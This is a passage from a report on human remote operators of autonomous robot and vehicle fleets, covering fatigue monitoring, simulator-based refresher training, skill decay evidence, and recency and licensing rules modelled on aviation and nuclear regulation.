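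People differ in how they blink, how fast their hearts beat and where they look, so comparing each operator with their own record from several well-rested shifts should prevent some false warnings. But an operator who responds slowly on purpose while the company records this baseline will look normal when tired. Operators can also tick "well rested" on a questionnaire without thinking, or look at a screen without paying attention to it. A test that plants faults at unpredictable times is harder to cheat, because the operator has to find the fault in the scene.

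Monitoring may also encourage risk. *A Fuzzy Model to Interpret Data of Drive Performances* raises the possibility that a sleepy driver will keep driving and rely on the alarm. A manager might extend night shifts because the software is supposed to catch anyone who nods off. The company should therefore keep its limits on working hours whatever the sensors show.

Operators have good reasons to object to this monitoring. A camera pointed at someone's face for a whole shift is intrusive, and heart data may reveal an illness that the employer has no right to know about. Zhou and colleagues report privacy concerns among their participants and warn that a company could reuse gaze data for workplace surveillance. They recommend limits on how long the company keeps the data, who can see it and what it may be used for. The company could also process video on the operator's own computer and keep only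 the warnings.

Another objection is that monitoring blames workers for a badly designed job. Managers can best answer this by using the results to change the job first. If most operators get warnings at around 4 a.m., the roster is a more likely cause than the operators themselves. Staff should be able to see and challenge their own records, and a warning alone should never be grounds for discipline. Managers can still deal separately with someone who repeatedly breaks a clear rule, such as a ban on watching films while on duty.

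### Alert but out of practice

Readiness also depends on recent practice, which cameras and wristwatches don't measure. An operator who passes every check described so far could still be unable to free a robot arm or drive a car off a kerb. The company therefore needs a record of when each operator last used each skill, whether that was in a real intervention or in training, and how well it went.

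Waymo's software already blocks agents from using tools they aren't certified for. But a certificate only shows that someone once passed a test, so software that assigns requests could also check when they last used the skill and whether they have had any recent alertness warnings.

Suppose a robot needs direct control and three operators are on duty. The company has decided that nobody should drive after more than 30 days without practice.

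| Operator | Alertness | Last drove a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | No warnings this shift | 140 days ago |
| B | Two long eye closures in the past hour | 6 days ago |
| C | No warnings this shift | 12 days ago |

The request should go to C, or wait if C is busy and the robot is safely parked. B needs to stop work and rest, and may be fit to drive again on the next shift. A can keep answering the questions that make up most of the queue, but needs a practice session before taking a driving request, even if A is wide awake.

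## Practising for failures that operators rarely meet

An operator who hasn't driven a robot for 140 days can recover some skill by driving an empty one round a yard. That won't prepare them for a car stalled on a tram line, which few operators will ever meet at work. A company has to recreate such events in a simulator or on closed ground, and can do so in seven steps:

1. Choose scenarios from incident logs and a hazard analysis.
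2. Decide how realistic the simulator must be for each skill.
3. Vary the cases.
4. Hide what will happen and when.
5. Have the operator make a first attempt without help.
6. Debrief, then practise again.
7. Repeat at spaced intervals.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from pilots, hospital staff and students running simulated plants, so applying it to remote operators takes some guesswork.

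### Choosing scenarios and replaying old ones

Incident logs cover only what has already gone wrong, so staff use a hazard analysis to look for failures that haven't happened yet. They go through each duty and ask what could fail in the robot, the network, the surroundings or the operator's judgement, and which failures could occur together. Waymo's unused 2 mph shoulder tool, for example, would appear only in the hazard analysis. The scenarios to practise first are those where a mistake would do serious harm and the average gap between real uses is longer than the skill is likely to last.

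Training can easily focus on one familiar emergency. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* points out that pilots repeatedly practise deciding whether to abandon a take-off after an engine failure. But a tyre burst at high speed can produce sensations they have never felt, and it makes that decision more complex.

Several companies train their remote operators on records from their own fleets. According to its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo uses hands-on simulations that replay recorded events. May Mobility recreates badly handled sessions in simulation and also discusses them with the agent one to one. Tesla's operators work through simulated real-world cases before a team lead approves them for live work. None of these companies has published evidence that the training improves later performance.

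Replays have realistic detail and a known outcome, but a recording can't react to the trainee. This matters little if the trainee only has to judge whether a school bus has its lights on. But if the trainee steers differently from the original operator, the recorded traffic doesn't respond, so training for remote driving needs a simulator that works out what would happen next. Replays of help requests also leave out cases where a robot should have requested help and didn't, and a collection of badly handled sessions contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

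Old requests also over-represent situations the software often needed help with at the time. If Motional's trainers drew cases at random from its 2022 records, about 90% of the practice would be on unusual static obstacles, which are now only about 6% of its remote interactions. A company should therefore review its collection of practice cases after every major software release. Zoox gives its staff more training when its tools change or its service area grows, and these would also be good times for a review. A few old cases are worth keeping because a software update can bring back an old failure.

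### How realistic the simulator must be

Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that training fast, accurate reactions required a highly realistic one. Still pictures were enough for some kinds of fault detection, if the fault was visible in a steady display and the operator had time to wait for the display to become steady. Faults that showed up as changes over time needed a moving simulation. The table applies her distinctions to robot fleets.

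| Skill | Simplest practice likely to be adequate |
|---|---|
| Recognising a school bus's stop arm | Still images from the robot's cameras |
| Judging whether a queue of traffic is moving | Recorded video |
| Remembering a rarely used procedure | The real control screen, with simple simulated responses |
| Steering despite network delay | An interactive simulator with the fleet's own controls, camera views and delay |
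| Picking up a crushed or slippery object | A real robot arm in a test area, because contact is hard to simulate |

Practice with clear video and a steady connection might be too easy. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 142 students learned a tracking task. Visual noise made them less accurate, but those who trained with it made fewer errors after a break than those who trained without it. This is a reason to include glare, dirty lenses and varying delay in remote-driving practice.

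Operators could also practise in virtual reality. *What should I do now?* reports that 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after short virtual-reality refreshers. The researchers measured them three times, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the test.

### Varying the cases and hiding their timing

A trainer who announces that today's session is about stalled cars has already done part of the operator's job, which is to work out what is wrong. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a simulator experiment by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. All 18 pilots tested responded correctly to emergencies presented the way they knew from training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise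 effects in the aviation context* lists the three emergencies as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When these events came as a surprise, the pilots responded more slowly and followed the procedures less accurately. A routine check would therefore have overestimated how well they would respond in a real emergency.

Another experiment tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft through 14 short runs, in which either an engine or the rudder failed. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and flew near-identical runs one after another. For the other ten, the timing, the wind and the side affected kept changing, and the first time they met each problem, they knew only that something would go wrong. This second group took longer to identify the failures during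 practice.

All 20 pilots then faced a new combination of failures, in which one engine lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight lost control in the air. The predictable group had performed better during practice, so practice performance was a poor guide to which method worked better.

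The difference is large, but the groups were small, and the test came too soon after the practice to show whether the benefit lasts for months. The researchers also changed variety and predictability together, so either might have produced the result on its own, though a company can easily change both in its own training.

Trainers can make an event surprising without making it frightening. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare or hard-to-explain events to cause surprise, and sudden, loud or threatening ones to cause startle. Operators who help stopped robots mostly need practice with surprise, while startle matters more for operators who handle collision alerts. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that startled or surprised people may abandon a well-learned procedure for the first idea that comes to mind.

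### Testing, practising and rehearsing

*Rethinking the Use of Tests* (Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan, 2017) pooled classroom studies and reported that students who take a practice test often do better later than those who restudy the material. It is less clear whether this applies to operating a machine.

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher in experiments with 240 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, some had a refresher of about 30 minutes, and everyone took an unaided test in the third week. One refresher group practised the start-up four times with a manual. Another made a single attempt without help, after the experimenter told them that a town's water supply depended on it. A third rehearsed mentally, for example by putting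 the steps in order and finding errors in a written sequence.

The table shows the mistakes students made in the final test, as a share of all possible mistakes. The last column is calculated from the published averages and spreads.

| Refresher | Fixed order of steps | Steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once | Benefit over no refresher, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
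| One unaided test | 39% | 60% | 48% | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Mental rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% | – |

Practice helped most, but the comparison favoured it because that group started the plant four times and the tested group only once. Some of the smaller differences between groups could be due to chance. It makes sense for operators to make an unaided attempt first, which shows what they would have done in a real event that day, and then do several practice runs to restore lost skills.

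Mental rehearsal is easy to do and can remind people of a sequence of steps, but they may still be unable to carry it out. In the task where the steps depended on a reading, students who had rehearsed mentally produced an average of less than one litre of purified output, compared with 106 litres for the practice group and 160 for the tested group. An operator could mentally review the steps for using Waymo's shoulder tool between training sessions, but not as a substitute for those sessions.

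Coaching during practice runs can make the skill last longer. *Impact of a Real-Time Feedback Device on the Quality of Chest Compressions* reports a randomised trial in which members of the public learned resuscitation with or without live feedback from a device. Over four months, the measure of how well they kept to the correct compression rate fell by 26% in the feedback group and 47% in the other. The loss of correct depth was about the same in both groups. The scored attempt should still be unaided, because operators won't have a coach in a real event.

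In the debrief, the trainer should ask what the operator saw and expected before showing the recording, because a steering error may have started with misreading the scene. Aurora investigates why an error occurred and may change its tools or procedures as a result, which is better than coaching each operator to cope with a confusing button.

### Spacing the refreshers

Continuing to practise after the first success helps, but perhaps not for long. Driskell's meta-analysis found a benefit of about 0.75 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, but most of its studies tested people within a week and none tested them after more than four weeks. In *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (2005), 218 students learned geography facts or word definitions. Those who kept studying after a perfect score remembered far more a week later, but most of the advantage disappeared over the following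 weeks. Extra repetitions in one session are therefore a poor way to prepare for an event that may be months away.

Practice works better when it is spread out, at least for physical skills. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) describe an earlier review in which over 80% of studies of movement skills found a benefit from spacing, compared with a third of studies of intellectual skills such as calculation. Spacing may therefore help an operator's steering more reliably than their judgement.

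Hospitals have tested short, frequent sessions on skills that staff seldom use. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies for paediatric CPR retraining of healthcare professionals?* describes a trial with 87 staff, some of whom practised chest compressions at least once a month with live feedback. A year later, they performed excellent compressions more often than conventionally trained colleagues. The monthly group also got more practice overall, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. In another trial, with 40 nurses and respiratory therapists, six half-hour sessions over six months improved skills more than the standard course.

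No study gives a single correct interval between refreshers. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* notes that some researchers found skills intact after 14 months, while others found a decline after six. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* reports that practical scores fell from 16.3 to 14.8 within two months, while scores on a knowledge exam rose from 16.6 to 17.6. A company that used only a written quiz would have missed the decline. The same experiment found no significant difference in decay between people trained in person and those trained by video, which suggests that some refreshers could be cheap enough to hold often.

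### Faults that nobody can simulate

A trainer can't build a scenario around a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge added that when a predictable fault has never happened, engineers may not know how the system will behave during it. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, think the task of capturing every rare driving situation may never be finished. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect unexpected events in aviation to become rarer and more individual as automation improves, which makes a checklist for each one increasingly impractical.

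Bainbridge's answer was to teach general strategies. Trainers can use events that they know about but the trainee doesn't, to give practice in solving problems with the information available. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. A robot company could include cases that the written procedure doesn't quite fit, and keep a few scenarios out of practice to test whether operators cope with something new.

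Researchers have taught airline pilots a general four-step routine for dealing with problems. The pilot calms down, calls out the basic flight readings, forms a hypothesis about the problem, and then makes a plan and carries it out. A remote operator could do much the same by keeping the robot stopped, describing aloud what each camera shows, saying what might be wrong and only then choosing an action.

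Such training may not prepare operators for unrelated failures. The 20 pilots in the twin-engine experiment also faced a false airspeed reading, and the group with varied practice did not handle it significantly better. That group had probably learned how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, rather than how to deal with surprises in general. Remote operators likewise need to understand principles specific to their robots, such as how delay affects steering or what the cameras can't see.

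### A quarterly session for moving a stalled car

This untested example assumes a fleet whose operators may drive a stalled car at low speed when nothing else works, and a simulator with the same controls, camera views, speed limits and delay as live driving.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | The operator answers routine requests. At an unannounced moment, one car needs direct control. The operator gets no help, and the trainer scores the attempt. |
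| 20–35 | Debrief with the recording |
| 35–70 | Four coached practice runs, for example at night, on a slope, with a dirty camera and with varying delay |
| 70–85 | Second scored attempt in a new scene, without help |
| 85–90 | Recording of results and any problems with the controls |

In one of the two scored attempts, chosen at random, the right decision is to leave the car where it is, perhaps because someone is sitting on the ground behind it. Otherwise operators would learn that every exercise ends with driving. To pass an attempt, the operator must:

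- check every camera view and name any hazards before moving the car
- move it only if that is safer than waiting for staff on the street
- touch nothing, stay on the paved surface and keep at least half a metre from any obstacle
- stop in a safe place and confirm that the car's software has resumed control, or keep the car still and call for help if it shouldn't move.

Operators also have a target of one minute for their first decision. The company wants a decision within two minutes on a real street, but the safety researcher David Woods warns, according to Aviation Week, that response times measured in a simulator may double in real events. A careful but slow operator gets extra coaching and does not fail. Speed can return before quality does. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, a single new attempt after a year's break brought people back to their original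 speed, but their stitching was still worse than before.

An operator who fails the first attempt but passes the second can return to driving duty. The practice worked, but the gap before it was too long, so the next session is in four weeks instead of three months. Anyone who fails both attempts cannot drive until they pass two new scenes on a later day, though they can still answer other requests. If they fail again, they repeat the full driving course.

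An operator who mishandles one stalled car in five has an 80% chance of passing a single attempt, but only about a 17% chance of passing all eight in a year (0.8⁸). As with planted tests, the whole team's results become informative sooner than one person's. If more than a fifth of operators fail the first attempt in any quarter, the company should shorten the interval between sessions for everyone and check whether the controls are causing the failures. For the invented fleet's 50 operators, the quarterly sessions take 300 hours a year, or about 0.3% of their paid time.

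## Setting recency rules, periodic checks and licences

Practice sessions help only if the company keeps holding them, and a busy manager can easily postpone training for an event that hasn't happened all year. Airlines and nuclear plants can postpone it less easily, because US regulations bar pilots and reactor operators from working if they haven't practised recently or have failed a periodic test. Rules for remote operators are much newer and mostly set requirements for starting the job.

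The table compares what different regimes demand. Recency means how lately, and how often, an operator has used a given skill.

| | To start | Recent practice | Periodic test | Route back after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline captains | Pilot certificate and a rating for the aircraft type | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days | Proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or simulator training every six | 3 supervised take-offs and landings |
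| US nuclear plant operators | Written exam and operating test | 7 eight-hour or 5 twelve-hour shifts a quarter | Operating test every year, plus a written exam in each training cycle | 40 supervised hours |
| Remote vehicle staff in California | Licence, permit and training requirements | None in the state's announcement | None in the state's announcement | None in the state's announcement |
| Waymo's remote agents (company rule) | Certification for each type of request | No published minimum | Recertification every six months | Remedial training after a mistake |

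Of these demands, only recent practice and periodic tests protect against skill decay.

### Three landings in 90 days

For US airlines, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the federal regulations (eCFR) requires a pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. All of them can be done in an approved simulator. Returning after missing the minimum is harder than staying in practice, because the pilot has to make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One take-off must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the lowest visibility the airline is approved for. The check pilot can demand further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as fit to return.

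Pilots can meet a minimum this low and still fly poorly by hand. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's simulator experiment averaged more landings in a month than the US rule requires in 90 days, yet a quarter of them flew outside licensing limits.

One likely reason is that the airline rule counts landings but doesn't require pilots to fly the approach by hand, so the autopilot can fly most of it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reported a rise in manual-handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Airlines could ignore this advice and still comply with the 90-day rule.

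Proficiency checks capture some of what a count of landings misses, because an examiner sees how well the pilot flies. But they can overstate the skill of pilots who know what to expect, as Casner's experiment with surprise emergencies showed.

Pilots outside the airlines follow eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, which sets a separate minimum for each skill. To carry passengers by day, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days while personally handling the controls. To carry them at night, the pilot must have made three of each in the dark, with every landing to a full stop. Flying on instruments requires six instrument approaches within six months, plus practice in holding patterns and following a course. For carrying passengers with night-vision goggles, the period is two months.

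A pilot who lapses in one of these skills loses only the matching permission. Someone who hasn't landed in the dark for four months can still carry passengers during the day. A pilot whose daytime landings have lapsed may fly without passengers to make up the missing ones. Under the instrument rule, a pilot can make up missing approaches during the first six months of a lapse, but after that must pass a proficiency check.

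This structure would suit remote operations well, since an operator could lose permission to drive and keep answering other requests.

### Counting shifts in a nuclear plant

The nuclear rule is based on time on the job. Under eCFR's *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, reactor operators must actively perform their role for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant and the handover procedures. The plant must also certify that the person's qualifications are current. Missing just one of the seven 8-hour shifts would require all 40 hours, so a plant has a strong reason to schedule the seventh.

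Seven uneventful shifts meet this minimum. They keep the operator familiar with the plant but give no practice in handling a loss of coolant. If a robot company copied the rule, an operator could qualify to drive a robot by spending 56 hours approving its plans.

Nuclear regulation fills the gap with compulsory training and tests. Operator licences last six years, during which operators complete repeated training programmes of up to 24 months each. eCFR lists 27 default exercises, which operators must do if they apply to the plant. Operators do 12 of them every year, including start-ups, shutdowns and losses of coolant or electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. They can use a simulator for any exercises they don't do at the plant. A plant may replace the list with a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

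The regulations also require supervisors or training staff to observe operators handling real or simulated emergencies, to catch those who haven't learned enough from the programme. Operators who do badly enter an accelerated programme. The plant must keep each person's exams, answers and test results until the licence is due for renewal. Similar records would let a robot company tell whether an operator has lost a skill or never learned it.

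Regular shifts keep operators familiar with normal conditions, and scheduled exercises give them experience of failures that rarely occur at the plant. This is close to the investment Bainbridge thought reliable automation would need.

These rules may soon change. In February 2026, the NRC announced a revision of the operator-licensing regulations in a set of slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). A broad proposal followed, and one of its aims is more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to a summary in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The summary doesn't mention the quarterly minimum, which was still in force in July 2026.

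### Rules for remote vehicle operators in late 2026

California adopted new rules for autonomous cars and trucks on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which have not changed, according to Inside Global Tech.

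California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, including licence qualifications and permit and training requirements. Some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in. The announcement does not mention a minimum amount of recent practice or repeated tests of operators' skills.

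Separating the two jobs is useful because a regulator can later set different practice requirements for each. California DMV's January 2026 draft, *Express Terms*, distinguishes them by real-time driving, which only a remote driver does. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department revised both definitions to match those of the engineering body SAE after companies objected that its earlier wording departed from industry standards.

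A testing permit is a poor substitute for checks on individual operators because it belongs to the company, which could replace its whole remote staff between renewals. The department had planned to change how long permits last, but went back to two-year renewals after companies commented.

Two other provisions may show more about whether staff are ready for urgent events. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. Any one operator probably handles such closures rarely. If a company repeatedly missed the two-minute limit, the regulator would have reason to ask how its staff practise, although the cause might equally be the software or a shortage of people.

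California has also stopped collecting a figure that could have helped outsiders estimate how much practice safety operators get at taking control. Test companies used to report every time a vehicle left autonomous mode, including precautionary takeovers by the person inside. They now report takeovers only when a malfunction prevented the software from driving reliably. The department concluded that the old figure gave little insight into safety. That is a fair reason to stop using it to assess software, but a precautionary takeover gives an operator as much practice as a necessary one does.

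Germany has separate rules for advising a vehicle remotely and driving it remotely. A 2021 law created the role of technical supervisor, who can approve a driverless vehicle's manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle from outside. A 2022 ordinance set entry requirements for the role, including a technical qualification and a driving licence. Another ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, as a five-year trial.

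Britain is putting most of the responsibility on companies. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that runs vehicles without a person in charge on board will need an operator's licence. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the government also license companies that drive vehicles remotely. How well a company licence protects against skill decay will depend on what the regulator asks about individual staff.

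In the United States, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on remote assistance in 2023. The guidance is voluntary, so following it is not a condition of getting or keeping an operator's licence.

### What companies require of themselves

Unlike entry requirements, Waymo's six-monthly recertification tests whether agents have kept their skills. If an agent spends the test answering typical requests, however, it shows little about their skill with the 2 mph shoulder tool. Even if the test includes that tool, the agent may go half a year between attempts at using it. Waymo also sets and marks the test itself, so outsiders can't judge how demanding it is.

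Nobody appears to license the people who operate delivery robots or humanoids. A company's own rules may be enough for a sidewalk robot that moves at walking pace. The lack of licensing matters more when an operator guides a humanoid through chores in a customer's home, where a mistake could injure someone and no official standard defines a competent operator.

### A 90-day rule for remote driving

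Suppose the company with 500 robots and 50 operators copies the pilots' rule, and lets operators take direct control only if they have done so in real service at least three times in the past 90 days. If these events come at random and any operator is equally likely to get the next one, the share who qualify at any moment is:

**share qualified = 1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)**

*m* is the average number of real uses in 90 days, which equals 90 divided by the average number of days between uses. The part after the minus sign is the probability of two or fewer uses in that period. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

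| Average gap between real uses | Average uses in 90 days | Operators who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9 | 99.4% |
| 20 days | 4.5 | 83% |
| 30 days | 3 | 58% |
| 50 days | 1.8 | 27% |
| 100 days | 0.9 | 6% |

Before the invented fleet's software improved, the average gap was 10 days, and nearly every operator would have qualified. When the gap later grew to 100 days, only about three of the 50 would have, so the company would often have had nobody on duty who was allowed to drive.

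In the 30-day row, operators average exactly the three uses required in 90 days, but chance leaves 42% of them short. A company that wants nearly everyone to qualify through real work needs events to come about three times as often as the rule requires.

Reserving direct control for ten of the 50 operators shortens their average gap between uses to 20 days, and about eight of them would qualify. The other two would still need another source of practice. If the software improved further, the group of ten would also have too few real uses. Once robots rarely need direct control, operators can't get enough real uses however the company assigns its staff, so simulated uses have to count towards the recency rule.

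With an average gap of 100 days, the typical operator would need about 2.1 simulated drives every 90 days to reach three in total. The whole team would need roughly 106. The quarterly session for a stalled car includes more than enough simulated drives. However, quarters can last 92 days, so an operator who practised on the same date each quarter could lose permission for a day or two. Holding the sessions every 12 weeks avoids this.

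### Deciding what counts as practice

If the rule accepted only real uses, an operator still short of the required drives with a week left might drive a car that needed only a short nudge. Simulator credit removes most of that temptation, and the company can also refuse to count drives that reviewers judge unnecessary.

Operators should get credit for simulated practice only if it includes the whole job. The airline rule requires crews to run the simulator as if in normal flight, without jumping to another position. A remote driver's simulated run should likewise begin with a help request and an unfamiliar street, rather than with the car already lined up for the manoeuvre.

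The three uses should not all fall on one day, because the 90-day rule would then let an operator go 89 days without driving. On the earlier illustrative decay curve with *b* = 0.1, performance would by then be about 64% of its starting level. Requiring one of the three uses to fall within the past 45 days would raise that minimum to about 68%. The gain is small because most of the decline on that curve happens early. The extra condition would matter more if a company's own tests show a steadier decline.

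The next table applies these points to a hypothetical company. Nobody has tested the numbers, and a company with its own measurements should use those instead.

| Duty | Recent practice | Periodic test | Route back after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a robot's plan | Five shifts in 90 days | Planted faults throughout the year | One supervised shift |
| Remote driving | Three drives in 90 days, real or simulated, one of them within 45 days | An unannounced scenario every quarter | Three supervised drives, one with extra delay and one where the car should stay put |
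| A procedure that nobody has used in real service | Two simulated runs in 90 days | A new scenario every six months | Repeat the training for that tool |

### Cost, evidence and changing tools

The time a recency rule takes up depends heavily on how operators requalify after a lapse. Suppose the invented company counted only real drives and required 40 supervised hours after a lapse, as nuclear plants do. If 47 of its 50 operators lapsed every quarter, they would spend 1,880 hours a quarter under supervision, about 7% of the team's paid time, and those hours might not include a single drive. If each operator instead did three supervised drives, taking 45 minutes in total, the same 47 people would need only about 35 hours and would practise the right skill.

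A small company would still find this expensive, because five operators need much the same simulator as 50. Regulators can scale the requirement to the danger. For example, operators of US research reactors need only four hours in the role each quarter, while those at power plants need at least 56. To return after falling short, research reactor operators need six supervised hours instead of 40. A regulator could ask much less of an operator who frees stuck sidewalk robots than of one who drives cars remotely.

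The weak evidence for recency rules is a more serious objection than their cost. Neither regulation gives a reason for its particular number (three landings or seven shifts), and no experiment seems to have compared emergency performance under different recency rules. Pilots who have practised recently do tend to fly more accurately, but no study has shown that forcing unwilling or weaker pilots to practise would produce the same benefit.

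A company can reduce this uncertainty at little cost by randomly assigning half its operators to practise every six weeks and half every 12. After six months, it would give everyone the same unannounced scenario, with the same time elapsed since each operator's last session. If the groups did equally well on their first attempts, and were large enough to reveal a difference that matters, the longer interval would probably be good enough for that duty. Until someone does this, periodic tests deserve more weight than counts, because a test can at least reveal an operator who has practised often and still performs badly.

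A single licence for all remote work would hide the differences between duties. California's two categories help, but they are still too broad. A remote assistant might confirm that a cabin is empty or guide a car past a fire engine, and practising the first doesn't prepare them for the second. Waymo's certification by type of request is closer to what the work requires. Too many categories would also be a problem, because each one reduces the number of people who can take a call at night.

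Remote tools also change faster than cockpits or control rooms, and a new screen layout could make last month's practice misleading. Nuclear regulations require operators to know about modifications to the plant and its procedures, and require plants to correct any mismatch between the simulator and the real controls. Similarly, when an update changes the controls or what the camera views show, a robot company should have the affected operators complete one simulated run before they use the tool in service, however recently they last practised.

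The airline rule can also help decide whether practice on one tool should count for another. The FAA can require a different number of landings for pilots of related aircraft if the airline demonstrates an equivalent level of safety. A robot company could apply the same test to two versions of its driving controls. It would count practice across versions only after operators trained on the old one had passed an unannounced scenario on the new one without help.
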